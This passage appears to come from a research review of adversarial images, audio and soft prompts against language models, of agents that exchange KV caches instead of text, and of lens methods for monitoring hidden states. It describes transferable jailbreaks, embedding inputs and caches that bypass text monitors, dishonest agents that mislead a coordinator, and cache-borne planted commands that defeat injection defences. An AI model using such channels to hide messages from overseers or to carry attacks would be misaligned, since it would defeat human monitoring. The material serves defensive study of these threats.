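*AudioJailbreak* tested attacks on a closed model, GPT-4o-Audio, using sounds built against each of eight open models. The attacks succeeded in 13 to 34 per cent of cases, depending on the source model. The sounds were not disguised from listeners. This is strong evidence that outsiders can attack closed audio models, but as with the picture jailbreaks, getting past a refusal is a different task from planting a new instruction.

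### Why text attacks transfer more readily

Text attacks often transfer better than image attacks. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised strings of typed tokens against two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from zero to 100 per cent, whereas images had shown little or no transfer between models of the same kind. In *JailBound* (2026), typed prompts built on an open Qwen model worked on two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.5 per cent of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 47.5 per cent.

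Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that pictures fail on other models because there are so many possible pictures that a search can easily find one that exploits the peculiarities of a single model, or even of eight models at once. An attack string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible values. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the number of possibilities has about 1.9 million digits. Cui and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they restricted the search, average success on four other models rose from 30 to 58 per cent.

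Gupta and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on where an attack enters the network. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input, but store the same two internal numbers in opposite orders. The first network outputs its first number, and the second outputs its second number. Adding 1 to the first number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second's. But any change to the original input affects both outputs equally.

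In the general version, φ(x) is the first network's internal vector for input x, and w is the set of weights that turns it into an output. The matrix Q describes how the second network's internal vectors differ:

f₁(x) = w · φ(x)

f₂(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

The two Q's cancel, so f₁ and f₂ are equal for every input. But adding a vector δ inside the network changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most effective attack on the first network, the second output is as likely to move in the wrong direction as the right one. The average size of its change is about √(2/(πH)) times that of the first output, where H is the number of entries in each vector. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2 per cent.

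Gupta and colleagues' experiments with soft prompts fit the theory, although they acknowledge that real networks don't differ by random rotations. Soft prompts trained to jailbreak one language model rarely worked on an independently developed one, but they consistently transferred between 13 versions of the same Llama model that had undergone different amounts and kinds of further training. The internal vectors of these versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

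According to this theory, a picture acts more like a change to a language model's internal vectors than like text, because it arrives through a connector that each developer trains separately. Gupta and colleagues found that no two of the vision-language models they compared had similar vectors just after the connector. When they bypassed the connector and optimised those vectors directly, the attacks did transfer. The theory is also consistent with the finding that pictures failed to transfer to the model whose connector had a different training history. However, Gupta and colleagues tested only models with a separate image encoder and connector, not models that process text and images together from the start.

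The image encoders also differ. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the fifth of each picture that mattered most to different models. For LLaVA and one version of CLIP, the overlap was 11 per cent of the total area the two selections covered, as it would be for two random selections. A perturbation concentrated on the parts that matter to one model may therefore miss the parts that matter to another.

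None of these accounts fully explains the difference between text and images, since success rates also vary among text attacks. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that strings from the best-known numerical search method worked on OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases. Six other methods, which generally produce readable prompts, worked in 15 to 71 per cent. Developers may have trained their models against the older, search-based method. Another possibility is that attacks transfer when many models have learned to interpret the input in the same way, as they have with readable prose and the contents of photographs.

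That would explain why misdescriptions transfer so well. It also fits another observation by Cui and colleagues, that patterns resembling written text appeared in the picture as they changed the search to improve transfer. If this holds generally, a perturbation that works on many models may contain something that a monitor's own model could recognise, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Open models, fine-tuned copies and closed services

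The second premise holds when an operator runs an open model unchanged, because an attacker can download the model and optimise a picture against it directly. The attacker doesn't need to know which open model will receive the picture, since a single picture can work on eight candidates at once. It is therefore risky for an operator to rely on keeping its choice of model secret.

Further training gives an open model some protection, but not much against a determined attacker. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, found that ordinary picture jailbreaks built for Qwen2-VL rarely worked on copies that had been trained further (fine-tuned). Pictures designed to survive such training succeeded in more than 86.5 per cent of cases, even on copies trained to be safer. A reply counted as a success if it included "Sure, here is" and no refusal. The typed prompt also told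 the model to begin that way, so the figure overstates what the picture did by itself. A commercial service can also inherit weaknesses from a related open model, as the voice agents that Chen and colleagues attacked did.

For closed services with no closely related open model, there is strong evidence that outsiders can alter what the model perceives, but weak evidence that they can make it follow instructions. Attackers could try to build a perturbation from the service's replies alone, by making many small changes and keeping those that help. But this could take very many queries, which the provider can log and limit. The present gap may not last, because the success rate for making six commercial models misdescribe pictures has risen from 0.1 per cent with an older method to 75 per cent with the newest one.

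An attacker targeting a closed model today has the easier option of writing the command in the image, as Nagaraja and colleagues did. This requires no access to the model's weights, but a monitor with good OCR can read the command.

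## Vectors passed directly between models

Someone who uploads a picture can only give the model the vectors that the image encoder produces from it. But some systems accept vectors directly from a file, a client program or another model. Whoever supplies those vectors can set their values freely, as researchers do when they train soft prompts.

### Downloaded prompts and servers that accept vectors

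A soft prompt is small enough to share like any other file. The five-vector prompt for the largest T5 model takes about 80 kilobytes at four bytes per number. A developer who downloads such a file gets the numbers and whatever description the publisher wrote. Because of prompt waywardness, the developer can't confirm that description by looking up the words nearest to the vectors. Soft prompts rarely work on unrelated models, but the publisher knows which model the file is for and can test it on that model before releasing it.

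Server software can also accept vectors from a client. vLLM, a program for running open models, lets a client put ready-made embeddings anywhere in a message. Similar software from NVIDIA checks the format and size of these vectors, then bypasses the tokenizer and the embedding layer. NVIDIA presents this as a privacy benefit because sensitive text never reaches the server, but it also means that a monitor on that server has no text to read.

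The precautions in vLLM are meant to keep the server running. Its developers recommend the option only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program, and the option is off by default (vLLM security advisory, 2026). A size limit stops a tiny file from expanding until it fills the memory. A soft prompt of the right shape and size would pass these checks regardless of what it made the model do.

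### How a cache replaces a written message

Models can also pass vectors to each other. The most common object in recent research is the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results of attention. In each layer, the model computes two vectors for every position, a key k and a value v. To process a new position, it computes a query q, compares it with the stored keys, and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match:

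output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. Storing the keys and values saves the model from recomputing them for every new token.

Suppose agent A has read a long contract and agent B must answer a question about it. In a text-based system, A writes a summary one token at a time, and B reads it and computes its own keys and values. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how two agents running the same model can skip the summary:

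1. A processes its instructions and the contract, which leaves a key and a value for every position in every layer.
2. In some systems, A then "thinks" for a few steps without choosing words. It feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, which adds entries to the cache but no tokens to the conversation.
3. Software joins A's cache to B's, layer by layer, and renumbers the positions so that they form one sequence.
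4. B begins to write. The sum above now includes A's entries, so B can draw on the contract as if it had read it.

A log of the conversation would contain A's instructions, the contract and B's answer, but no message from A to B. If A had written a summary, a reader could check whether it left out or invented a clause. An operator who kept A's full input could run A again and compare the new cache with the one B received. This would repeat much of the computation, and a match would show only that A's cache came from that input. If another organisation runs A, the operator may not have the input.

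*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods of this general kind. Some pass embeddings or hidden states instead of caches. One, Vision Wormhole, feeds the sender's reasoning into the receiver's image input in place of the usual visual tokens.

Caches are large, so developers also compress them. In the systems *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes, each agent adds its own entries to the cache it received, so the message grows with every agent. The paper's compression method keeps 10 to 20 per cent of the positions. Another method Liu covers saves each agent's cache to disk with four bits per number and reloads it later. A bad cache, once reloaded, could affect future conversations without leaving anything readable in their logs.

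### What agents gain by skipping text

The usual argument for passing caches is that words discard information. Liu calculates that a token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can hold tens of thousands. But a message can contain many tokens, and much of a hidden state's content may be useless to the receiver. Liu also warns that a larger message is not necessarily more informative.

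Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, divided the evidence for each question among several "specialist" agents. A coordinator then answered using either short written statements from the specialists or their full caches. On 65 questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 15 exactly right with the statements and 22 with the caches. On 7,405 questions from another benchmark, HotPotQA, the caches raised the score from 24 to 45 per cent. On the 65 questions, the caches also cut the estimated response time from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds but took up about 279 megabytes per question.

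These comparisons favour the caches, because each cache covers all of a specialist's evidence while the written statement is brief. Longer statements might have narrowed the gap. When Brito and Baquero put all the evidence into one written prompt, the model got 18 of the 65 questions right. With so few questions, the difference between 18 and 22 means little. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which passing internal states matched text but never beat it.

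### Whether the receiver uses the message

A higher score doesn't prove that the receiver learned anything from the sender, because an extra cache might help the receiver whatever question it came from. Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (August 2026) by replacing the sender's cache with one from a different question. They left the receiver and its prompt unchanged, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the mismatch between cache and question.

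One test used invented facts that only the sender received, such as which of four nonsense names went with which code word. The receiver had to pick the right name from four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three systems, over 1,500 trials each. LatentMAS passes the whole cache between copies of one model, KVComm passes the cache from 11 of 36 layers, and C2C uses a trained translator to pass a cache between two different Qwen models.

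| System | Right cache (%) | Cache from another question (%) | Cache with irrelevant facts (%) | Cache of zeros (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100 | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| KVComm | 32 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| C2C | 23 | 23 | 21 | 6 |

LatentMAS conveyed the facts perfectly, KVComm conveyed a little, and C2C conveyed nothing that the test could detect. When given a cache from another question, LatentMAS scored well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the receiver used the wrong facts. About 64 per cent of its answers matched the other question's list, so a cache can also mislead its receiver.

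The right cache gave Qwen3 little advantage over a mismatched one on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone. Across three sizes of the model, the two caches gave average scores within 2.8 percentage points of each other on school mathematics and science questions. Cheng and colleagues chose that margin because it is the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers had reported. On medical exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.2 per cent with the right cache and 74.8 with a mismatched one, but a cache of zeros lowered its score by 14.7 points. Comparing the right cache only with zeros would therefore have made the message seem responsible for a benefit that any well-formed cache provided. Mistral-Nemo, a model from a second family, also showed no detectable advantage from the right cache on these benchmarks, but its results were too variable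 to establish the same 2.8-point limit.

A smaller audit, Zhang and Emu's *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), found more benefit from the message's content in one case. The smallest of the three Qwen3 models showed a 15-point gain on harder mathematics problems. Substituting a message from another problem cut the gain by 6.7 points, so just over half of it did not depend on having the right message.

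So caches are most useful when the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, which is also when reading the message would be most useful to a monitor. Text could also convey the invented facts. When Cheng and colleagues wrote them into the receiver's prompt, every model in the main test answered at least 98 per cent of the questions correctly.

### A dishonest sender

In Brito and Baquero's system, each specialist sent a short written statement along with the cache, so that a verifier model could check the statement and exclude any specialist that failed the check. The researchers then told one specialist to support a wrong answer they had chosen for each question. The coordinator gave the chosen wrong answer on 27 of the 65 questions. Its correct answers fell from 21 to 15, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

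The verifier rejected honest specialists almost as often as dishonest ones (47 per cent against 51 per cent), so the coordinator lost good evidence and accuracy fell further. In other tests, the researchers corrupted the cache but left the written statement plausible, and the coordinator got none of the 65 questions right. Adding the verifier raised this only to 9 or 10, depending on the type of corruption. A check for unusually large numbers caught every crude corruption, but an attacker with full access to the coordinator's model could evade it.

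### Passing caches between different models

A cache normally works only with the model that produced it. To pass one between different models, developers train a mapper that converts the sender's keys and values into ones the receiver can use. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the receiver's safety training in 24 combinations of models and mappers. Each pair of models came from the same family (Qwen, Llama or Ministral).

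Even without an attack, the receiver's compliance with harmful requests rose significantly in 13 of the 24 combinations, by up to 24.6 percentage points, and fell in four of the Llama combinations. When the researchers replaced the sender with a public model that had its safety training removed, compliance rose in all 24 combinations, by 16 to 45 points. The receiver kept most of its general ability, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the problem.

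Baser and colleagues also tested planted commands on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted documents. It followed 0.4 per cent of the commands when it read the documents itself. When a smaller model read them and passed on its cache, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed 26 to 30 per cent with the four default mappers and 44 per cent with another.

The mapper was not the main cause. When the undefended version of the same Llama model read the documents and passed its cache directly to Meta-SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign followed 32 per cent of the commands. Much of the defence evidently takes effect while the model reads the document, and a model that receives a finished cache skips that step.

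Safety also weakened when the models came from different families. Compliance with ordinary harmful requests rose significantly, by up to 33 points, in four of six tests with mappers between Llama, Qwen and Ministral models.

A text monitor could have read all of these requests and planted commands, but only at the first model, which received them as text. If an operator monitors the main agent but not its cheaper helpers, the commands reach the main agent in a form the monitor can't read. The remedy is to give the monitor the original input, as it is for a filter that never receives an uploaded image.

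### Private information in caches

A cache covers everything the sender read, including material it would have left out of a written message. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct an agent's private inputs from the caches it shared. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the attack succeeded in 87 to 89 per cent of cases across two benchmarks and two ways of connecting the agents.

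The researchers then trained a filter that alters each cache before the agent sends it. They trained the filter and the decoder against each other, so that the decoder learned to recover the private input while the filter learned to prevent this without impairing the receiver's work. The best version reduced the attack's success to between 22 and 26 per cent and lowered the agents' task scores by one to four points, though a stronger decoder might recover more.

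### What a signature or watermark proves

Someone with access to the connection between two agents could alter a cache on the way. Brito and Baquero address this with a signed manifest, a short record that travels with the cache and identifies the sender, the session and the model. It also includes digests of the written statement and the cache. A digest is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if the data change. The sender computes an authentication code from the manifest and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone without the key has changed the cache, the codes won't match.

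The check accepted all 774 honest messages in a replay of earlier experiments and rejected all 295 altered ones. Many of the stored records described the caches without containing all their numbers, but separate tests confirmed that changing a single number makes the check fail. When the coordinator discarded the cache that failed the check and used the rest, it got 22 of the 65 questions right, as many as in the original test without an attack.

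*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) adds a faint watermark to the cache's keys and values, calculated from the sender's secret key and the current input. The watermark is designed to be disturbed by tampering, which the operator can detect by comparing the cache with the watermark it should contain. The method detected tampering in all 1,500 test handoffs with no false alarms. In another test, it flagged all 17 altered layers and none of the 19 unaltered ones. The watermark also survives when later agents add to the cache, which helps an operator trace where in a chain the tampering happened.

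Neither method shows whether the sender was honest. If an agent reads a forged invoice, or decides to lie, it can sign the resulting cache with its own valid key. Brito and Baquero explicitly exclude this case. Beheshti and Xu say that checks further along the chain partly cover an agent that re-marks a corrupted cache with its own key. But those checks concern where the cache came from, so a false claim from a legitimate source can still pass. The manifest also ties a written statement to a cache without showing that the two agree.

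The LCGuard filter makes private inputs harder to recover, but doesn't check whether what remains is true or safe. Baser and colleagues built HandoffGuard, a filter for the receiving end that adjusts a translated cache so that the receiver answers as it would have if it had read the text itself. Against senders without safety training, HandoffGuard brought compliance with harmful requests to within 4.5 percentage points of the receiver's normal rate. It worked less well against planted commands. Their success rate fell from 30 to 10 per cent, partly because the receiver refused more often. An attacker who knew HandoffGuard's weights could still get around it.

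### From prototype to product

These systems are still mostly research prototypes. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, a paper from October 2026, deployed agents of this kind communicate only in text. The experiments here used open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and most methods in Liu's survey require both agents to run the same model.

However, parts of this technology are already in commercial use. Baser and colleagues point out that production servers routinely move caches between machines and store them for reuse, and that companies are beginning to offer translated caches as a hosted service. Reusing a model's own cache for text the server has on record doesn't reduce what a monitor can read, but the monitor can't read the message when a cache replaces text that an agent would otherwise have written.

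Nobody appears to have built a tool that turns a relayed cache into text for a monitor. The LCGuard decoder comes closest, but Asif and colleagues built it to measure leakage. It recovers what the sender read, not what the cache will make the receiver do. Verbalisers, which describe a model's hidden states in words, are another possible starting point. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that they can pass existing tests using only information from the conversation transcript.

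A monitor's decoder would also conflict with privacy filters. LCGuard makes caches harder to decode, whether the decoder belongs to a thief or an auditor. An operator who wanted both could let the monitor read the cache before filtering, but the monitor would then have access to all the private information the filter is meant to protect.

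## Reading internal states with the logit lens and related lenses

Nearest-token decoding translates an input vector into words before the model processes it, and for soft prompts those words are often misleading. A monitor with access to the model's internals could instead translate the hidden states a few layers later, using methods called lenses. The simplest is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

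### How the logit lens works

The logit lens turns the hidden state into token scores after every layer, not just the last. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, a toolkit for newer open models, writes it in this form:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · Norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at one position after layer ℓ, and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step. W is the output vocabulary matrix, which has one row per token, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities. Each layer adds an update to the state it receives, so the final state is h_ℓ plus all the later updates. The logit lens leaves those updates out to show what the model would predict if processing stopped at layer ℓ.

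In this example, the vocabulary is *open*, *the* and *door*, with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) in W. The model has received "open the" and must predict the next token. The table shows the hidden state at the position of *the* through three layers, without the rescaling step.

| After layer | Hidden state | *open* (%) | *the* (%) | *door* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | 12 | 87 | 2 |
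| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 31 | 19 | 51 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 95 |

After layer 1, the top token is still the input word, *the*. By layer 3 it is *door*, which is not in the prompt. Nearest-token decoding would return *the* for this position because it uses only the input vector. So the logit lens tends to show the model's prediction of the next token, while nearest-token decoding estimates what the input was. The logit lens could therefore help with monitoring, where an input's effect matters. But it is awkward to use on images, because the model has no next word to predict in the middle of an image.

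The logit lens also works better on some models than on others. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small version of OPT, two older open models, the lens's top token was often the input token. For GPT-Neo, the lens systematically gave some tokens more probability than the model's final output did. One reason is that models represent information differently from layer to layer, while the output matrix suits only the last layer.

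Their remedy, the tuned lens, replaces each hidden state h_ℓ with A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ before applying the logit lens. The researchers trained a separate matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ for each layer to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This greatly reduced the bias and made the predictions more accurate, and training took less than an hour on eight GPUs. But a trained lens may learn to predict the final answer without showing what the intermediate state represents. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, contrast it with the newer Jacobian lens, which needs no such training and decodes a state by how small changes to it affect the output on average.

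### Comparing visual tokens with words in sentences

Nearest-token decoding and the logit lens both compare a vector with a fixed table of single tokens. Krojer and colleagues argue that it is better to compare a hidden state with that of a word in a sentence, which reflects the words before it. For their method, LatentLens, they ran nearly three million short captions from Visual Genome, a collection of described photographs, through each language model. They stored the words' hidden states at eight layers, with up to 20 examples per vocabulary token at each layer. To describe a visual token, LatentLens finds the stored states from any layer with the highest cosine similarity to it and returns the captions they came from. For a patch showing part of a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

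Krojer and colleagues tested LatentLens on 15 vision-language models: the nine pairs in which they had trained only the connector, and six finished models. At each layer they sampled 100 image patches. For each patch, they gave GPT-5 the top five words from one method and the picture, with a red box around the patch and its surroundings. GPT-5 counted the patch's token as interpretable if at least one of the five words named something in the box, described a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the picture.

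By this standard, averaged over all models and layers, 68 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32 per cent for nearest-token decoding and 24 per cent for the logit lens.

The researchers checked the judge, GPT-5, by labelling 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human labels in 84 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.68. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but the annotators had developed the method themselves, and most cases had only one or two annotators.

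The standard is lenient because a method gets five attempts and objects outside the box also count, so some matches will be luck. GPT-5 rated about 12 per cent of one connector's visual tokens as interpretable when the connector had completed only 100 of its 12,000 training steps. But luck can't explain much of a 68 per cent rate, and about two thirds of the LatentLens matches named something visible in the marked area, which the test didn't require.

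### Differences between layers and models

The older methods' results varied widely between models. Nearest-token decoding made 34 to 62 per cent of visual tokens interpretable in the pairs built on the language model OLMo, but less than 20 per cent in those built on Qwen2. The logit lens made less than 25 per cent interpretable in the early layers of all nine pairs. Its share reached 60 to 80 per cent in the late layers of the OLMo pairs, but three of the other pairs never showed the same rise. With LatentLens, the share stayed between 60 and 85 per cent in nearly every layer of nearly every pair, though it dropped to about 53 per cent at the last layer of some OLMo pairs.

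Results for the six finished models varied more. LatentLens averaged 86 per cent on Molmo-7B-D and 78 per cent on Molmo-72B, but only 33 to 35 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few stored states that were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they rescaled the vectors so that each number varied over a similar range, interpretability in the affected models stayed at roughly 50 to 80 per cent across all layers. An operator who used the uncorrected version as a monitor would have seen much the same words for very different pictures.

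The tuned lens did not help with images, even though the researchers trained it on visual tokens from 2,000 of them. The table shows the percentage of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers, for four of the nine pairs.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) | LatentLens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
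| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

A likely reason is that a tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final prediction at each position. These pairs learned to predict only caption words, so nothing in their training made the final prediction at an image position describe the image.

Another reason nearest-token decoding fails seems to be that visual tokens enter the model in a form that typed words reach only after several layers of processing. At the input, visual tokens were usually most similar to the stored states of words from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. Nearest-token decoding compares them only with the embedding matrix, so it misses these matches.

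Whether a model gradually turns a picture into words probably depends on how its developers trained it. In the nine pairs from the same study, many visual tokens kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their own starting vectors through the middle layers, while typed words often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Shanbhag and colleagues also found that image representations change little inside PaliGemma. But in Qwen2-VL, whose developers had also trained the language model on images, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

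### What an interpretable token leaves out

All these figures concern the content of ordinary pictures. A visual token with a readable match, such as "clocks", may also contain information about colour, position or anything else the encoder picked up. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words their method returns influence the model's answers. The words also vary for reasons unrelated to the picture. When the researchers retrained a connector with a different random seed, only about half of each token's top five matches stayed the same, though the new ones were similar in meaning.

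LatentLens can return only phrases from its collection, which is drawn from Visual Genome captions describing objects and scenes. Nearly half of the matches were nouns. Someone looking for planted instructions would need to add commands to the collection. Even then, the method would return the closest stored phrase, even if it was a poor description.

In one of the study's control experiments, which is more worrying for monitoring, the researchers trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, instead of to write captions. The share of interpretable tokens fell from 72 to 38 per cent, and none of the top matches were the same as before. The tokens that remained interpretable mostly matched generic words such as "upper" and "background". Visual tokens are therefore easy to interpret partly because developers train connectors on captions. An attacker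 who optimises a picture for some other effect has no reason to keep its tokens interpretable.

Written words in images are a more favourable case. In one example, the best LatentLens matches were exactly the words in the image, while the logit lens produced continuations, such as "potato" at the patch showing "couch". A lens might help find a written command that the model has picked up but OCR has missed, though Krojer and colleagues did not test this.

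Correcting the logit lens can also make its output more informative. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the lens to late layers of a vision-language model and got mostly commas, articles and prepositions for image patches. After the researchers removed a component that visual tokens shared with text in general, the lens returned "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" for the same patches. These are selected examples, but they show that an uninformative result can come from the lens rather than the vector.

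### Spoken words inside speech models

Lenses also recover words from speech. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models that receive speech as a sequence of sound units from a fixed list. The training data switched between speech and text within the same sentence, but the models were not trained to transcribe speech. The researchers counted a spoken word as recovered if its first text token ranked among a method's top ten at any layer and at any moment during the word.

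The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.2. The probe is a small classifier that the researchers trained on speech with known words.

| Method | Current word, synthetic speech (%) | Next word, synthetic speech (%) | Current word, natural speech (%) | Next word, natural speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 62 | 24 | 72 | 27 |
| LatentLens | 68 | 41 | 40 | 20 |
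| Trained probe | 88 | 31 | 89 | 57 |

The rates were far higher than for other words of similar frequency, so the lenses did pick up what the speaker had said. Some errors sounded like the spoken word or part of it. The logit lens gave "line" for "lime", and "pack" partway through "Pakistan". It also returned "London" in the middle layers when a recording stopped at "The capital of the United Kingdom is", although nobody had said "London".

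*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which applied the logit lens to a speech model while it was still listening to the user. After the user had said "pros and", the intermediate layers gave "con" and "cons", correctly predicting the user's next word, "cons". A monitor that treated such output as a transcript would attribute words to users before they had spoken them.

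The counting rule also overstates how well the lenses would work for monitoring, because Sternberg and colleagues knew which word to look for. Without that knowledge, a monitor would have to pick the word out of ten candidates at each of about 28 layers, for every sound unit. Recovery also depended on training, and the logit lens recovered less than 6 per cent of words in models trained on speech and text that were never mixed within a sentence. For ordinary speech, a speech recogniser is simpler and its output is much easier to read.

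### Planted commands and altered inputs

There is much less evidence on inputs designed to steer a model. The most direct test used typed commands. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, an open language model, questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added command to print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer at every layer and trained a detector on the normal prompts to flag unusual patterns. They scored the detector on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it ranked every prompt with a command as more suspicious than every normal one.

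With the tuned lens, one detector scored 1.00 on five of the tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four, and it generally did worse with the logit lens. But a simpler check, which measured how unusual the middle layer's hidden state was and produced no words, scored 1.00 on the same five tasks and on a sixth. Pettyjohn and colleagues have since reproduced the main detection results with a type of trained lens that needs less compute. The result is useful for detecting that something has happened, but it doesn't show that a lens can recover a command, because the detector used only the probabilities of the permitted answers, and anyone could have read the command in the prompt.

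*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary result in which the logit lens ranked a concealed harmful concept highly in the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, although the image looked harmless. The concept had a name, so a vocabulary could express it. *HiddenDetect* (2025) uses the same projection onto the vocabulary more narrowly, to measure whether the model's internal state leans towards refusing a request. This detects the model's reaction to an attack without describing what is in the image.

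No published study appears to have applied a lens to the optimised images and sounds that make a model answer in Spanish, lean towards positive answers or email a user's messages to a stranger. It is therefore unknown whether a lens would show words for these effects. In the email case, the command would probably appear in the hidden states just before the model wrote it, but a monitor could then read it in the output anyway. A lens would be far more useful if it gave an earlier warning, at the image positions.

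LatentLens has the same gap for soft prompts, and Krojer and colleagues suggest trying it on them in future work. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, generate whole descriptions of soft prompts instead of matching them to the vocabulary one vector at a time.

### When a vector behaves like a word

Some vectors that match no token do behave much like one. A reasoning model normally picks one token at each step and feeds that token's embedding back in. In a variant called soft thinking, it feeds back an average of the embeddings of several likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

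e = Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ

This average usually doesn't equal any token's embedding, so the model receives a continuous input at every step. Supporters hoped that a model could use these averages to follow several lines of reasoning at once.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They found steps where the model was choosing between two words that led to different continuations, and gave it a blend of the two, weighted 0.6 to 0.4. They also ran the model with each word alone, then compared the top tokens from the logit lens at every layer.

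For the first two or three layers, the blend's tokens increasingly overlapped with those of both words. After that, the overlap with the 0.6 word rose until the blend's top ten included all five of that word's top tokens. The overlap with the 0.4 word fell, but not to zero, because the two words shared some top tokens. In effect, the model came to process the blend as the 0.6 word.

The model's outputs supported the same conclusion. Over nearly a million steps of reasoning about competition mathematics problems, its next prediction after a blend was usually almost identical to its prediction after the most probable token alone, and often completely different from its prediction after the second most probable token. Many natural blends probably gave most of their weight to one token, so the 0.6/0.4 test is more demanding. Some blends did send the reasoning in a new direction, and these small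 departures added up over a long answer.

Nearest-token decoding would have described most of these blends well. In the earlier toy example with *open* at (1, 0) and *close* at (0, 1), a 0.6/0.4 blend is at (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.57 from *open* and 0.85 from *close*. The nearest word is also the one that dominates the model's behaviour.

A vector close to a word does not always behave like that word. The soft prompts of Khashabi and colleagues stayed close to their target texts and did unrelated tasks. How a vector was made may matter more than where it lies relative to words. Wu and colleagues averaged two embeddings without searching for a blend that had a particular effect. Training a soft prompt is a search for a chosen effect, and it can find vectors that the model does not treat like their nearest words. The blending result is therefore reassuring about vectors that arise in ordinary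 use, but it is little evidence about vectors that an attacker has chosen.

An operator can test any case as Wu and colleagues did, by running the model once with the vector and once with its nearest word. The word is a fair description if the predictions match across many requests, and misleading if they differ.

### Using a lens as a monitor

A lens requires the model's hidden states, so only someone who runs the model can use it. A company that buys access to a closed service has to rely on the provider to apply the lens. An operator who can read the hidden states could pass the words the lens produces to an existing text monitor.

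The computing requirements are manageable. For each language model, LatentLens needs about 13 hours to build its collection and 26 gigabytes to store it. After that, a search takes about 29 milliseconds per image. Keeping just 1 per cent of the collection cuts storage to about 250 megabytes, and in a test on three pairs it lowered the share of interpretable tokens only from 72 to 67 per cent. Trained lenses used to require much more computing resources for large models. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced the number of trained values by up to 98 per cent, which made it practical to train 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

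Reading the results is harder. For a single picture in PaliGemma, listing the top five tokens at every image position and layer produces 92,160 entries. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Nine of the ten who finished found behaviour that looked interesting, but they had trouble drawing general conclusions, and one student produced too many charts to look through.

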